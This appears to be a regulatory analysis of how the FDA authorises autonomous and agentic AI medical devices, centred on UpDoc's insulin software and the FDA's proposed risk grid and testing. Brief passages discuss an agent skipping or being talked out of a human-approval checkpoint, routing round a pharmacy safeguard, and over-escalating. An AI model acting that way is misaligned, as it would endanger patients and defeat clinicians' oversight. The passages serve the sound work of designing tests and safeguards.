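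Automated insulin dosing systems moved from PMA, the FDA's most demanding route, to 510(k) clearance in under six years. The agency approved Medtronic's MiniMed 670G under a PMA in 2016, and its *Breakthrough Devices Program* page lists PMA supplements for that system in June 2018 and for the MiniMed 770G in August 2020. In December 2019 the FDA granted a De Novo request for Tandem Diabetes Care's Control-IQ controller, creating a class II device type for controllers that can work with other companies' pumps and sensors. The Omnipod 5 system received 510(k) clearance in January 2022.

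The FDA also cleared d-Nav, a slower kind of autonomous dosing device, through the 510(k) route in 2019. Topflight Apps, a software developer, describes it as a patient-facing autonomous insulin titrator, meaning that it adjusts the dose over time and tells the patient how much to take.

The FDA's 2023 guidance on physiologic closed-loop control applies the same thinking to other treatments. A closed-loop device measures something in the body and automatically adjusts treatment in response. The guidance advises manufacturers to plan for faulty sensor data, differences between patients, and users who stop paying attention because the device usually works correctly. It also recommends a fallback mode, a safe state that the device enters when automatic control is no longer reliable. For example, an insulin system that loses its sensor signal can return to a preset delivery rate.

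Like these devices, the heart-failure agent adjusts a drug in response to measurements, in this case weight and blood pressure. Glucose readings show fairly quickly whether an insulin dose was wrong, but body weight is a cruder guide to a diuretic dose because it also changes with meals and clothing. The agent also cannot detect a dangerous fall in potassium until somebody takes a blood sample.

### What the precedents have that an open-ended agent lacks

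The insulin precedent shows that an autonomous device can be authorised even when the risk is serious. IDx-DR and the insulin controllers each do one narrow task, and their manufacturers could specify every possible output in advance. IDx-DR gives one of two results, and the controllers set an amount of insulin within fixed limits. This made it possible to define an error and count how often it happened.

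An open-ended agent has no such list of outputs. The clinician's dose range limits one of the heart-failure agent's actions, but not what the agent might tell a patient who reports chest pain. A manufacturer can sample the possible conversations, but it cannot give an error rate for all of them as IDx could for its photographs.

Fallback is a subtler problem. The precedents fall back when something measurable goes wrong, such as a blurred photograph or a lost sensor signal. A developer can easily program an agent to respond similarly, handing over to a nurse when the scale stops transmitting. A fluent but mistaken plan based on good readings is harder to catch, because the readings may not trigger a handover. A second model could check the first, but the developer would then have to show that the checker catches the errors that matter.

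A developer can make an agent much more like the precedent devices by restricting it to a fixed menu of actions and enforcing dose limits in conventional software. Each restriction makes authorisation more plausible, which is probably worthwhile for a first product even though it makes the agent less open-ended.

### Generative and agentic products so far

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* found no sign of an authorised generative AI-enabled device, which agrees with what the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive in September 2026. UpDoc's platform complicates this finding. The company calls the platform agentic, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), and the department's statement holds only if the FDA does not consider the language model integral to the device.

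Several other generative products have Breakthrough designation, which companies often announce in terms that make it sound like approval. The programme is for devices that could treat or diagnose life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions more effectively. The company gets priority review and more contact with FDA experts, including the option to agree a clinical trial protocol in advance. A designated device must still meet the same standard for authorisation as any other before it can go on sale.

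By 30 June 2026 the FDA had granted 1,320 designations, of which 210 (16%) had led to marketing authorisations. This share shows that a designation guarantees little, but it is not a success rate because many of the other devices are still in development.

| Product | What it does | Legal status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UpDoc | Converses with patients about insulin; a fixed algorithm sets the dose | 510(k) clearance |
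| First Read (Aidoc) | Drafts chest X-ray reports | Breakthrough designation, not authorised |
| Cognita Chest X-Ray | Drafts chest X-ray reports | Breakthrough designation, not authorised |
| Modella AI's pathology tool | Analyses pathology images and clinical data | Breakthrough designation, not authorised |
| RecovryAI | Generative clinical application for patients | Breakthrough designation, not authorised |
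| Limbic | Delivers therapy by phone through a voice agent | In the TEMPO pilot, not authorised |

The two X-ray products are generative but hardly agentic. A radiologist keeps final approval of First Read's reports, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*. The product shares its architecture with Aidoc's cleared software for triaging abdominal CT scans, so the same technology supports one authorised device and one still awaiting authorisation. Hall (2026), in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*, reports that Cognita's model made X-ray interpretation 18% more efficient in preliminary data, but this figure does not measure how often the drafts were wrong.

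RecovryAI and Limbic are closer to the agents the FDA is asking about, because they deal with patients directly. Giese (2026), in *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, calls Limbic's therapy device agentic. The device's place in the TEMPO pilot does not mean the FDA has found it safe and effective. Steptoe notes that no AI device is authorised for mental health. A cardiovascular agent funded by ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, is still in development.

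Other agents may have received Breakthrough designation without the public knowing. The FDA generally cannot disclose a Breakthrough request or its outcome before it authorises the device, unless the company has made the information public.

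## UpDoc, the insulin software cleared in December 2025

UpDoc is the closest thing to an authorised medical agent so far. It is a prescription phone app that converses with adults who have type 2 diabetes and tells them how much insulin to take. Its maker, also called UpDoc, applied for 510(k) clearance on 29 September 2025, and the FDA granted it 85 days later, on 23 December, according to the entry for K253281 in the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database.

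The FDA classified the software as a drug dose calculator, a class II device. Dose calculators come under an old regulation for devices that predict lung function, and that regulation does not address conversation or AI. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy Innolitics, notes that the regulation has no detailed list of special controls, unlike many newer ones. The predicate was the d-Nav System, insulin software that the FDA cleared in 2019.

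### How UpDoc sets a dose

A clinician first enters a treatment plan in a web portal. The plan specifies the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. It also sets out what should happen if the patient's glucose is too low or too high. The patient then logs glucose readings, meals, symptoms and insulin taken, by typing, chatting or speaking. The app can also receive readings from a glucose meter or a continuous monitor.

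A cloud program called the Conversation Service, or UpDoc Agent, talks to the patient and collects the data. A separate Clinical Service calculates the dose from the clinician's settings. This calculation is deterministic, so the same data always produce the same dose.

The FDA (2025) published the company's own summary of the submission together with the clearance letter. In it, UpDoc compares its product with d-Nav:

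| Feature | UpDoc | d-Nav |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in dose | 20% by default, but the clinician can set a different limit | 20%, or up to 30% for increases in plans that combine long-acting and mealtime insulin |
| Time between increases | 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin | At least a week |
| Decreases | Daily if needed; repeated decreases trigger a clinician's review | Daily if needed |
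| How patients enter data | Keypad, chat or voice | Keypad |
| Symptoms | Can change the dose or lock the system | Not an input |

UpDoc can raise a dose faster than d-Nav. Nine increases of 20%, one every three days, would multiply the dose by about five in 27 days (1.2⁹ ≈ 5.2), while four weekly increases of the same size would about double it. A fivefold rise would happen only if the patient's glucose stayed above target throughout, and the clinician's maximum would probably stop it first. The patient's safety depends heavily on the settings the clinician chooses.

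UpDoc does not diagnose symptoms. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan covers, the software follows the plan, which may mean changing the dose or locking the system. If the plan does not cover the symptom, the system locks and the app tells the patient to seek medical attention. Locking is a sensible fallback for an unforeseen problem because the software has no instructions for handling it.

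The lock works only if the Conversation Service recognises that the patient has reported a symptom. Someone who mentions feeling "a bit wobbly after lunch" may be describing low blood sugar. The software could also record a reading of 118 mg/dL, which is within a typical target range of 80 to 130, as 180, which is high. The calculator may then correctly apply its rule to the wrong number. Innolitics also considers the main risk of the design to be that the language model extracts the wrong facts from the conversation, and thinks the model is unlikely to invent a dose.

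### The evidence behind the clearance

UpDoc reported software, cybersecurity and human factors testing. Human factors testing checks whether the intended users can do critical tasks without dangerous mistakes. The participants were clinicians and adults with type 2 diabetes, who varied in their experience with technology and in how well they managed their condition. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* concluded that users could operate the software without errors that would compromise safety or treatment.

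The reviewers assigned the software a "major level of concern" because a bad insulin recommendation could harm a patient. They accepted the company's documentation of the software's design, testing, hazard analysis and cybersecurity.

The company states in its summary that "no clinical testing was performed." UpDoc did not have to show that its patients achieved better glucose control or avoided dangerously low blood sugar, because it relied on substantial equivalence to d-Nav. By contrast, the retinal screening software IDx-DR, which had no predicate, went through a 900-person trial.

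Neither document gives numerical test results. They omit the number of participants in the human factors study and how often the Conversation Service misrecorded what patients said. The FDA may well have seen such figures, since its reviewers mention comprehensive testing across the expected situations, but a clinician deciding whether to prescribe UpDoc cannot look them up.

### The authorised change plan

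The FDA also authorised a predetermined change control plan, which lets UpDoc make certain changes without a new submission. The decision summary announces six categories of change but lists only five. The company's summary also has five, so "six" is probably a mistake. The FDA's list covers:

- default settings and clinical definitions, including the glucose target, the number of readings in an average, the maximum dose a clinician can set, and what counts as a symptom of low blood sugar;
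- insulin products, including newly approved ones and updated dosing ranges;
- dosing features, such as carbohydrate counting, corrections before meals and sliding scales (tables that match a dose to the current glucose reading);
- the user interface, including new languages such as Spanish and Mandarin;
- methods of data entry, such as new glucose monitors, Apple HealthKit or voice commands.

Some of these changes are substantial. Raising the maximum dose loosens a safety limit, and carbohydrate counting adds a calculation that a patient may rely on at every meal. The company describes the dosing category more modestly, as expanding existing options "within the cleared dosing logic". The FDA may have accepted carbohydrate counting because d-Nav already offers it.

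Before UpDoc releases a change, the software must pass every automated test of its individual parts, how they work together and its existing functions. Clinical experts must review the change, and the company must assess whether it creates new risks for users. Data from a new source must exactly match the values a person would have typed in, with no errors in unit conversion. UpDoc must then tell patients and clinicians what has changed through the app, the portal and updated instructions.

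The plan also requires the dosing logic to stay deterministic and the core clinical decision-making to stay the same. UpDoc therefore cannot use the plan to let a language model choose the dose. If the company departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it needs a new 510(k).

These criteria are better suited to calculation software than to conversational software. Testers can check whether an imported glucose reading matches the original, but it is harder to define a perfect score for understanding a patient who describes symptoms in Mandarin. The FDA lists new languages as interface changes, but a conversational product would need to understand a new language as well as display it.

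None of the five categories mentions replacing a language model or rewriting its prompts. The company would have to assess such a change under its normal procedures and decide whether it needed a new submission. This is a significant gap in the public record because the product's safety depends on what its conversational software detects.

### The founders' trial

A small clinical trial at Stanford had already tested the idea behind UpDoc. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial, which used a voice assistant on an Amazon smart speaker. Sharif Vakili is now UpDoc's chief executive.

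The researchers recruited adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start or adjust a once-daily, long-acting insulin. They randomly assigned 39 people to two groups, and 32 completed enrolment, 16 in each group. For eight weeks, one group reported their glucose readings and insulin use to the assistant every day, and it gave them an updated dose under a protocol their clinician had chosen. The other group received usual care and kept an online log, with daily reminders from a speaker.

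| Result over eight weeks | Voice assistant | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the optimal dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Patients who reached the glucose goal | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Average change in fasting glucose | Down 46 mg/dL | Up 23 mg/dL |
| Average adherence to insulin | 83% | 50% |
| Average number of dose adjustments | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Episodes of non-severe low blood sugar | 11 | 10 |

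Frequent dose adjustment probably explains most of these large differences. Patients in both groups saw a diabetes professional only 1.3 times on average, so those in usual care had few chances to get a better dose. The researchers did not compare the assistant with a voiceless app that used the same rules, so the trial cannot show what conversation added. They also acknowledged that most of the data were self-reported and that worsening glucose in the usual-care group may have exaggerated the benefit.

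Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar, but this is weak evidence of safety because only 16 people used the assistant. Even if the true risk over eight weeks were 17%, a group of 16 would have about a 5% chance of having no cases.

The trial is also limited evidence for the product the FDA cleared. The trial's assistant ran on Alexa and followed fixed rules, and the researchers did not design it to choose doses independently. The cleared app supports 14 insulin products, including mealtime insulins that the trial did not test. UpDoc (2026) mentioned the "landmark clinical trial" when it announced the clearance, but its summary for the FDA reports no clinical testing.

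### Whether UpDoc is the first cleared agent

UpDoc did not announce the clearance until 25 June 2026. It claimed to have the first FDA-cleared software medical device that uses patient-facing large language models, and the first cleared "agentic clinical AI platform". In the company's example, the platform detects that a patient's glucose is drifting, starts adjusting the insulin within limits approved by a doctor, triggers a follow-up test and logs everything in the health record.

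The FDA documents describe a narrower product, consisting of the insulin instructions and a clinician portal that opens within the health record. They do not mention ordering tests, and the term "language model" does not appear in the decision summary, the clearance letter or the company summary attached to the letter. UpDoc may offer the other functions as software that is not a device, or may have added them later. Allegheny Health Network, one of its early customers, was still describing integration with its health records as a future step.

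Some outside evidence suggests that UpDoc uses language models. Innolitics cites 2024 trade reporting that the company's technology used several, including GPT-4. It also cites a patent that describes configuring a language model to collect patient data. Neither proves what was in the version the FDA reviewed.

Innolitics was also unsure in June whether the announcement referred to K253281 or to a newer clearance. A week later, HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) identified it as K253281. *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, also dated the clearance to December.

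In July, Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) reported that the FDA had cleared "an artificial intelligence agent". The health department told MedTech Dive in September that no authorised device was generative. The two statements are consistent only if the FDA regards UpDoc's language model as just a way to enter data. That reading is strained, because patients report symptoms by talking to the product, and the FDA has not publicly explained its view.

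ARPA-H, the federal health research agency, announced in September that it wanted to create the world's first FDA-authorised clinical agentic AI system. It chose UpDoc as one of three teams it would fund to develop a patient-facing agent for heart failure. UpDoc said it already had an FDA-authorised system of this kind.

"First" claims are common in this market. Pennic (2026), in *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI*, called MODI the first mobile app to give autonomous insulin dose adjustments directly to people with type 2 diabetes who inject insulin, but d-Nav and UpDoc already gave such patients their next dose through a phone app.

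UpDoc's claim to have the first cleared device with a patient-facing language model may well be true, but the public has to rely on the company's account of what the FDA reviewed. Calling the device the first cleared agent is harder to justify. The software is autonomous in that it adjusts doses without a clinician approving each one, but a clinician writes the treatment plan, and the FDA documents describe no function that lets the software make its own.

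### What the clearance means for agents that choose treatment

UpDoc's clearance shows that a conversational product can be cleared through the 510(k) route without clinical testing if a fixed algorithm makes the treatment decision. Another developer could use the same design for a heart-failure agent, with a clinician setting the rules for the diuretic dose, a language model collecting weights and symptoms, and conventional software calculating the dose. The agent would still need a suitable predicate, and insulin software might not be similar enough.

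UpDoc's clearance would be a much weaker precedent for an agent that chose the drug or dose itself. The reviewers accepted UpDoc's calculation partly because it resembled d-Nav's, and a model that reasoned its way to a dose would raise different safety questions, which UpDoc's design avoids. The clearance also provides no public benchmark for how accurately a model must understand patients or how good its treatment decisions must be.

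Steptoe expects later applicants to give the model slightly more control over the decision with each new product. The 510(k) route could encourage this because each cleared device can serve as a predicate for the next.

UpDoc's heart-failure project may test how much the FDA will let a language model do. ARPA-H says a rules system built by clinicians will check every action the agent proposes before the agent carries it out. Depending on how UpDoc builds the system, the language model could move from collecting data to suggesting treatment, with fixed rules approving or blocking its suggestions. ARPA-H requires an application for FDA authorisation within 24 months of the contract award.

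## How risk and competence would be assessed before authorisation

UpDoc's clearance set no public benchmark for an agent's conversational or clinical abilities. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA described how it might assess them. It would place each generative function on a risk grid, and the function's position would help determine how much testing the finished device needed. The FDA has not adopted the grid or the tests as policy, and a company that used both today would still have to meet the ordinary legal standard for its route to market.

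### The risk grid

The grid's horizontal axis shows what a function does and how independently it does it. Crowell & Moring's lawyers list four positions:

- informational and non-directive, such as a score for a patient's risk of a future cardiovascular event;
- informational and action-directing, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care;
- action-taking, with a health professional supervising;
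- action-taking and fully autonomous.

The vertical axis shows how serious the harm could be if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

Prescribing a drug, assigning a diagnosis and starting a set of clinical orders all count as taking action. Such functions would generally carry more risk than informational ones, but risk also depends on the consequences. In the FDA's example, software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed strep throat carries less risk than software that starts the orders for a clot-dissolving drug in a stroke patient, even if the level of supervision is similar. An unnecessary course of antibiotics usually does modest harm, while a clot-dissolving drug can cause fatal bleeding, especially if the stroke was caused by a bleed.

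A chatbot that only gives information could rank higher on the risk grid than an agent that acts. According to Innolitics, the FDA gives a low rank to advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy, but a high rank to advice about going to hospital with chest pain or adjusting long-acting insulin.

The FDA is considering several adjustments to its risk rankings, based on who uses the output and how. A patient may be less able than a doctor to spot a mistake, and a generalist less able than a specialist. Users often cannot check a measurement or a processed signal at all, so the FDA might rank functions that produce them as higher risk, even when those functions don't tell anyone what to do. It would judge a conversational product on realistic whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can end with an instruction.

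Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Here, more autonomy means less oversight, which makes an error more likely to cause harm. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a highly autonomous function may make fewer errors than a closely supervised one. The grid has no axis for the error rate, which nobody knows before testing. It can therefore help decide how much to test a device, but not whether the device is safe enough to sell.

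### Where the heart-failure agent would go

The FDA has not placed an agent like the heart-failure one on the grid. The positions below are plausible for the agent's functions that count as device functions.

| Function | Activity | Consequence of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Detects worsening and alerts the clinic | Informational; more directive if it says what to do | Towards severe, because a missed alert delays treatment |
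| Advises the patient to eat less salt | Informational, action-directing | Usually limited |
| Tells a breathless patient whether to seek emergency care | Informational, action-directing | Severe |
| Decides that a blood test is needed and orders it | Action-taking, autonomous | Limited for an unnecessary test; potentially severe for a missing one |
| Changes the diuretic dose | Action-taking; supervised or autonomous | Severe |

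The dose function is the hardest to place on the activity axis because a clinician sets the allowed range but does not approve each change. A developer could call this supervision, while an FDA reviewer could call the agent fully autonomous within the range. The reviewer would have the better argument, since nobody can stop a wrong dose before it reaches the patient.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected in its comments to the FDA that the grid gives companies and reviewers no consistent basis for placing a device on either axis. It asked for objective criteria and worked examples from different areas of medicine. The dose function shows why the request is reasonable. One workable criterion for the activity axis would be whether a qualified person sees each action before it takes effect, with enough time and information to stop it.

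The consequences axis has a similar problem. The FDA is considering moving patient-facing functions up this axis, but a patient's inability to check an output makes an error more likely to cause harm without making the harm worse. The Chamber opposes treating these functions as riskier just because a patient uses them, and contrasts a tool that gathers points for a future appointment with one that recommends changing medication immediately. The horizontal axis already separates those two tools. A patient's lack of training should still count when no clinician will see the output, as with most of the heart-failure agent's messages.

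Assessing the risk of each function separately also suits agents poorly. If an agent uses a summary of the medical record to set a dose, an invented kidney result in the summary could lead to an overdose, even though the summary looks like low-risk information. Ranking the summary by the most serious action that depends on it would make more sense.

### Cliff edges between the categories

The FDA could expect more evidence for riskier functions, but Covington's lawyers point out that it does not say how much it would expect in each region of the grid. The Chamber's warning about sharp category lines applies here, because a small difference in how a company describes its device could greatly increase its regulatory burden.

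If evidence requirements differed sharply between risk categories, a developer could avoid the stricter ones with a small design change. Suppose the FDA required a prospective trial for the heart-failure agent to set doses autonomously, but accepted a review of old records for supervised dosing. The developer could move the device to the lower category by adding a screen on which a nurse approves each dose. If the nurse had to approve 200 doses an hour, with 18 seconds for each, the device would not be much safer.

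Scaling the evidence more smoothly would reduce the incentive to do this but wouldn't remove it, so the FDA would also have to assess how well the supervision works. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati (WSGR), the agency has raised the possibility of testing the human and the AI as a team. A developer who claimed credit for the nurse's approval would then have to show that nurses catch bad doses when working at the speed the clinic expects.

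A position on the grid would not determine a device's legal class. WSGR's lawyers say that the FDA designed it this way, although they think the grid offers clues to the agency's thinking about classification. The Chamber asks the FDA not to let the grid become a classification system in practice. Existing devices support keeping the two apart. Automated insulin controllers act without approval and can cause severe harm, yet some are class II devices, because special controls can manage their risks. (They are not generative, so the FDA would not actually place them on this grid.)

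### Examining a device like a doctor

Conventional software testing relies on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. The FDA wrote that the range for generative devices "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Medical boards likewise cannot test a doctor on every patient the doctor will meet, so they test a selection of abilities, and supervisors then watch the doctor work.

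The FDA is considering a similar approach for devices, which it calls "competency-based" and which draws partly on academic proposals to license medical AI. In the first stage, benchmarking, non-clinical tests would measure the device's abilities. The second, clinical confirmation, would check how the device performs in real or realistic use.

In both stages, the company would test the finished device and not just the foundation model, because the same model can behave differently with a different prompt, document retrieval method or user interface. A model's passing score on a medical licensing exam would therefore be weak evidence that the heart-failure agent works, since the agent also depends on a home scale, a record system and a pharmacy connection.

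The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability. It wants companies to show how well a device performs particular tasks under defined conditions, and where it fails. The Chamber is right about the word. An examiner can infer a good deal about a doctor from a limited exam because the doctor has also had years of training, and because someone who can manage a complicated case can usually do simple tasks such as reading a bathroom scale. Language models' strengths and weaknesses are less predictable. A company could also advertise that its device "passed a competency assessment", which patients would take to mean much more than it does.

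The disagreement about substance is smaller. The Chamber's list of tasks includes gathering information, choosing suitable treatment options and recognising when to escalate, and the FDA's proposed tests cover much the same tasks. The FDA would also select tests to fit a device's intended use. The results could be called "performance on specified tasks" without any loss of meaning.

Lenz has a different complaint about the vocabulary, which is that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already carry out. Verification checks that a product meets its specification, and validation checks that it meets users' needs. Companies have to document both in their quality systems, so the new names might confuse them. This bears on an older dispute about whether generative AI needs new pathways. The industry group AdvaMed argued that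 the FDA's existing tools were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update them, according to Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*. If Lenz is right, the testing proposals fit existing practice better than their names suggest, and the difficult part is deciding what to test.

### The ten benchmarking elements

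The FDA's possible tests cover safety, clinical proficiency and generalisability, meaning whether an ability holds across different patients and conditions. Agents would also face tests of agentic competence. Innolitics lists ten elements, and the table shows the nine that are not specific to agents. The heart-failure agent examples are illustrations and do not come from the FDA.

| Element | What the tests would examine | Possible test for the heart-failure agent |
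|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | Time to escalation; false reassurance; too much or too little escalation | A patient mentions severe breathlessness late in a chat about shopping |
| Staying within scope | Manipulation, hidden instructions and gradual drift; excessive refusal | A patient begs for antibiotics |
| Handling uncertainty | False confidence; failure to defer to a clinician | Two guidelines disagree about a dose |
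| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special populations | A patient has started taking ibuprofen, which can worsen fluid retention |
| Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions; settling on an explanation too early | A weight jumps on the day the patient buys a new scale |
| Working with numbers | Dose calculations, unit conversions, implausible values | A reading in pounds arrives labelled as kilograms |
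| Communication | Health literacy, empathy, coercive language, over-reliance | A patient has to explain a dose change in their own words |
| Robustness | Repeated runs, paraphrases, order of inputs, long conversations | The same symptoms arrive in a different order |
| Subgroup performance | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, literacy levels | A patient describes swollen ankles in a regional dialect |

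A device could fail several of these tests by being too cautious. If the tests did not penalise excessive caution, an agent could avoid missing any emergency by sending every patient to hospital. Hall Render's lawyers list the harms of over-escalation as unnecessary care, wasted resources, anxiety and a gradual loss of trust. The loss of trust could also endanger patients, since someone who has made three unnecessary trips to the emergency department may ignore the next warning.

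The two kinds of error differ in severity. A missed case of fluid on the lungs can kill, while an unnecessary trip usually takes up an afternoon. Because a single accuracy score would hide this difference, the heart-failure developer would have to set a separate limit for each kind of error and justify both limits before seeing any results.

### Agentic competence

Innolitics lists three abilities under the tenth element: planning within safe limits, recognising tool errors, and stopping for a human before an irreversible action. A tester has to assess these in a working environment, with a simulated patient, a medical record and tools that respond to the agent's actions, because marking its answers to questions can't establish whether it has any of them.

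To assess how well an agent plans, a tester would have to score the order and timing of its steps. For example, a patient has gained two kilograms in three days, which suggests fluid retention and perhaps a higher diuretic dose, but the patient's blood pressure is low and the last potassium result is six weeks old. One agent raises the dose and then orders a blood test. Another orders the test, waits for the result and then raises the dose. By the end of the week, both have taken the same two actions, so a tester who looked only at the final record would give them the same mark. The tester would also have to decide in advance which plans are acceptable, because there may be several.

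Tool errors range from obvious to almost invisible. If the laboratory system returns an error message, the agent can simply try again or call for help. A plausible potassium result that belongs to another patient is harder to notice, as is a pharmacy system's confirmation of an order it never sent. Testers can plant faults like these and count how many the agent detects. They would also need to include correct but unusual results, because an agent that rejects every surprising number would be useless in a disease that produces many of them.

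The test should continue after the agent detects a fault. By the time it detects that the scale is wrong, the agent may already have used a bad reading to change yesterday's dose. To recover safely, it would have to find the actions that relied on the bad reading, reverse those it can and tell a clinician about the rest.

Irreversible actions are not always easy to identify. A clinic can cancel a prescription until the patient takes the tablet. It can correct a message, but the patient may already have acted on it. For the heart-failure agent, a sensible checkpoint would come before the new dose reaches the patient, even though the order technically remains reversible for hours.

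A developer can build that checkpoint by instructing the model to ask for approval, or by programming the pharmacy connection to reject any order that lacks a nurse's approval. With the first design, testers must measure how often the model fails to ask or is persuaded not to. The second design is much stronger because the safeguard doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. Testers would still have to check for ways round it, such as the model telling the patient to take two of the tablets they already have.

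The nurse can also make mistakes. If one proposed dose in 100 is wrong and nurses catch 80% of the wrong ones, one wrong dose in 500 still gets through. If tired nurses catch only half, one in 200 does. Testers could measure how many errors nurses catch by mixing deliberately wrong proposals into a simulated workload. Many provider groups told the FDA that developers, not clinicians, should answer for a device's safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate it (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). A developer whose safety case relies on a human check should at least have to show that the check works.

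According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA asks whether agents need additional evaluation or oversight because they act in multiple steps, use external tools and leave fewer opportunities for human review. Hall Render reports that the agency also asks how acceptance criteria, the results a device must achieve to pass, should account for an agent's independence, tools, supervision and chains of actions.

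*Agentic AI*, from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), addresses part of the problem, with practice areas that include limits on what an agent can read and change, human verification, audit logs and failure handling. Audit logs are essential for the tests described here, because a tester cannot judge a sequence of actions without a reliable record of it. General-purpose agent tests are of limited help. MLCommons (2025), an industry and academic consortium, warned that existing agent benchmarks were not designed to inform decisions about real-world deployment, especially where errors could have severe consequences. Its working group proposed a maturity ladder that products would move up as evidence of their reliability grew.

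### What an agent would have to score

The pass mark depends heavily on how errors accumulate across a chain of actions. If errors are independent and uncorrected, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would make at least one error in about 18% of 20-step tasks (1 − 0.99^20).

To complete 99% of its 20-step tasks without error, the same agent would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time. A developer would need about 6,000 flawless trials of each step to have 95% confidence that the step's failure rate was below 0.05%. The developer would need only about 300 flawless runs of the whole task to have the same confidence that the task's failure rate was below 1%. Testing whole tasks also avoids assuming that errors are independent. Step-by-step tests would still be useful for finding out why a task failed.

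An acceptance criterion for an agent should apply to the whole task, with a stricter limit for dangerous errors, such as a doubled dose, than for minor ones, such as a clumsy reminder.

Lenz argues that the FDA discusses how to measure a device against a standard without explaining how a company should write requirements for a product whose outputs vary. In device development, acceptance criteria come from design inputs, the written requirements that a product must meet. Lenz thinks the question of how to write them should arguably come before any discussion of risk and testing.

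A developer could already write testable requirements for part of the heart-failure agent. These might require the agent to stay within the clinician's dose range, to raise the dose only if it has a weight from the past 24 hours, and to alert a nurse if potassium falls below a set level. Each requirement can become a pass-or-fail test, and conventional software can enforce most of them.

The conversation is much harder to specify. "Gives appropriate advice about symptoms" is too vague to test, and a list of approved answers would defeat the purpose of using a generative model. A developer could instead list the dangerous things the agent might say or leave out and set a maximum rate for each, but this would cover only the hazards someone thought of. Lenz's criticism therefore remains strongest for the open-ended part of an agent, where the FDA most needs a new method.

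### Exam questions the model has already seen

A foundation model is trained on enormous quantities of text, which may include the questions and answers of a public benchmark, so a high score may show only that the model remembers the answers. The FDA recognises this problem, known as contamination. It also recognises saturation, when most products score so well that the test no longer distinguishes between them, and the problem of test cases that do not represent real patients.

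One possible remedy is to keep the test secret. The FDA asks whether qualified third parties could hold sequestered datasets, which developers would not see, or carry out parts of the assessment. Innolitics favours shared benchmarks because reviewers could compare scores across submissions. A company that fails a secret test, adjusts its product and tries again still learns something about the test, even if it never sees a question, so whoever runs the test would have to limit the number of attempts or keep replacing the cases.

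Testers can also use a simulator, which can generate new patients for every run and vary their histories, their readings and the tool failures the agent encounters, so there is no fixed set of answers to memorise. But simulated patients behave as their designers expect, and may answer every question clearly and weigh themselves at the same time each morning. The FDA asks how companies should account for differences between synthetic and real data. Clinical confirmation is the obvious stage at which to measure those differences, by comparing the agent's errors with real patients to its errors in the simulator.

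The FDA suggests that companies fix their methods and scoring rubrics in advance, and that the experts who grade the answers be independent of both the company and the model's developer. The same independence would be expected of a language model used as a grader. Innolitics, which sells testing and regulatory services to device makers, has long argued for using such models because human experts are slow and expensive. It suggests, for example, that clinicians grade 1,000 of 10,000 reports and that a model trained on their grades do the rest.

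This could work well for common errors, but rare, serious ones are harder to measure this way. A set of 3,000 cases with a serious error rate of 0.1% would contain about three serious errors, and a grader that wrongly flagged 5% of the good cases would produce about 150 false alarms. Clinicians could recheck the flagged cases in a few days, but they would have no reason to recheck a dangerous answer that the grader had passed. The developer would therefore need a separate estimate of how often the grader misses serious errors, preferably from a test set in which experts had planted many of them.

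### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Benchmarks may not predict how a device performs with real patients and busy clinicians. The FDA is therefore considering five kinds of further evidence, which Innolitics ranks roughly from least to most demanding. A prospective study would not always be necessary.

In a retrospective evaluation, the company runs the device on data from past patients. This suits a device that drafts X-ray reports, because the image stays the same whatever the software does. It suits an agent less well, because old records cannot show how a patient would have answered a question nobody asked, or how their weight would have changed on a dose they never received.

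Shadow deployment connects the device to a live clinic but keeps its outputs away from patient care. For an agent, this method works properly only up to its first action. If the heart-failure agent would have raised the dose on Monday but the clinician left it alone, Tuesday's weight reflects the clinician's decision, and the agent is responding to a patient it has not treated. Testers can still judge each day's proposal separately, but they can't observe how the agent's decisions build on one another over a fortnight. The Chamber has asked the FDA for examples of when shadow testing would be reliable enough to support a submission. A single-output device would be a good example, unlike an agent that adjusts treatment over weeks.

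Standardised patients are actors trained to present a medical problem consistently. They can respond to the agent's questions, become confused or conceal a symptom, and nobody is harmed if the agent gives bad advice. But actors cannot show how a body responds to a drug. The testers would have to supply the weights and blood results, so the test would again depend on the simulator's assumptions.

The FDA also mentions clinician adjudication, in which experts judge the device's handling of real cases, with or without knowing which output came from the device. Blinding matters because experts may rate a device's answer more harshly or more generously than an identical one from a colleague. For an agent, the experts would have to review the whole sequence of actions, which takes far longer than judging one answer.

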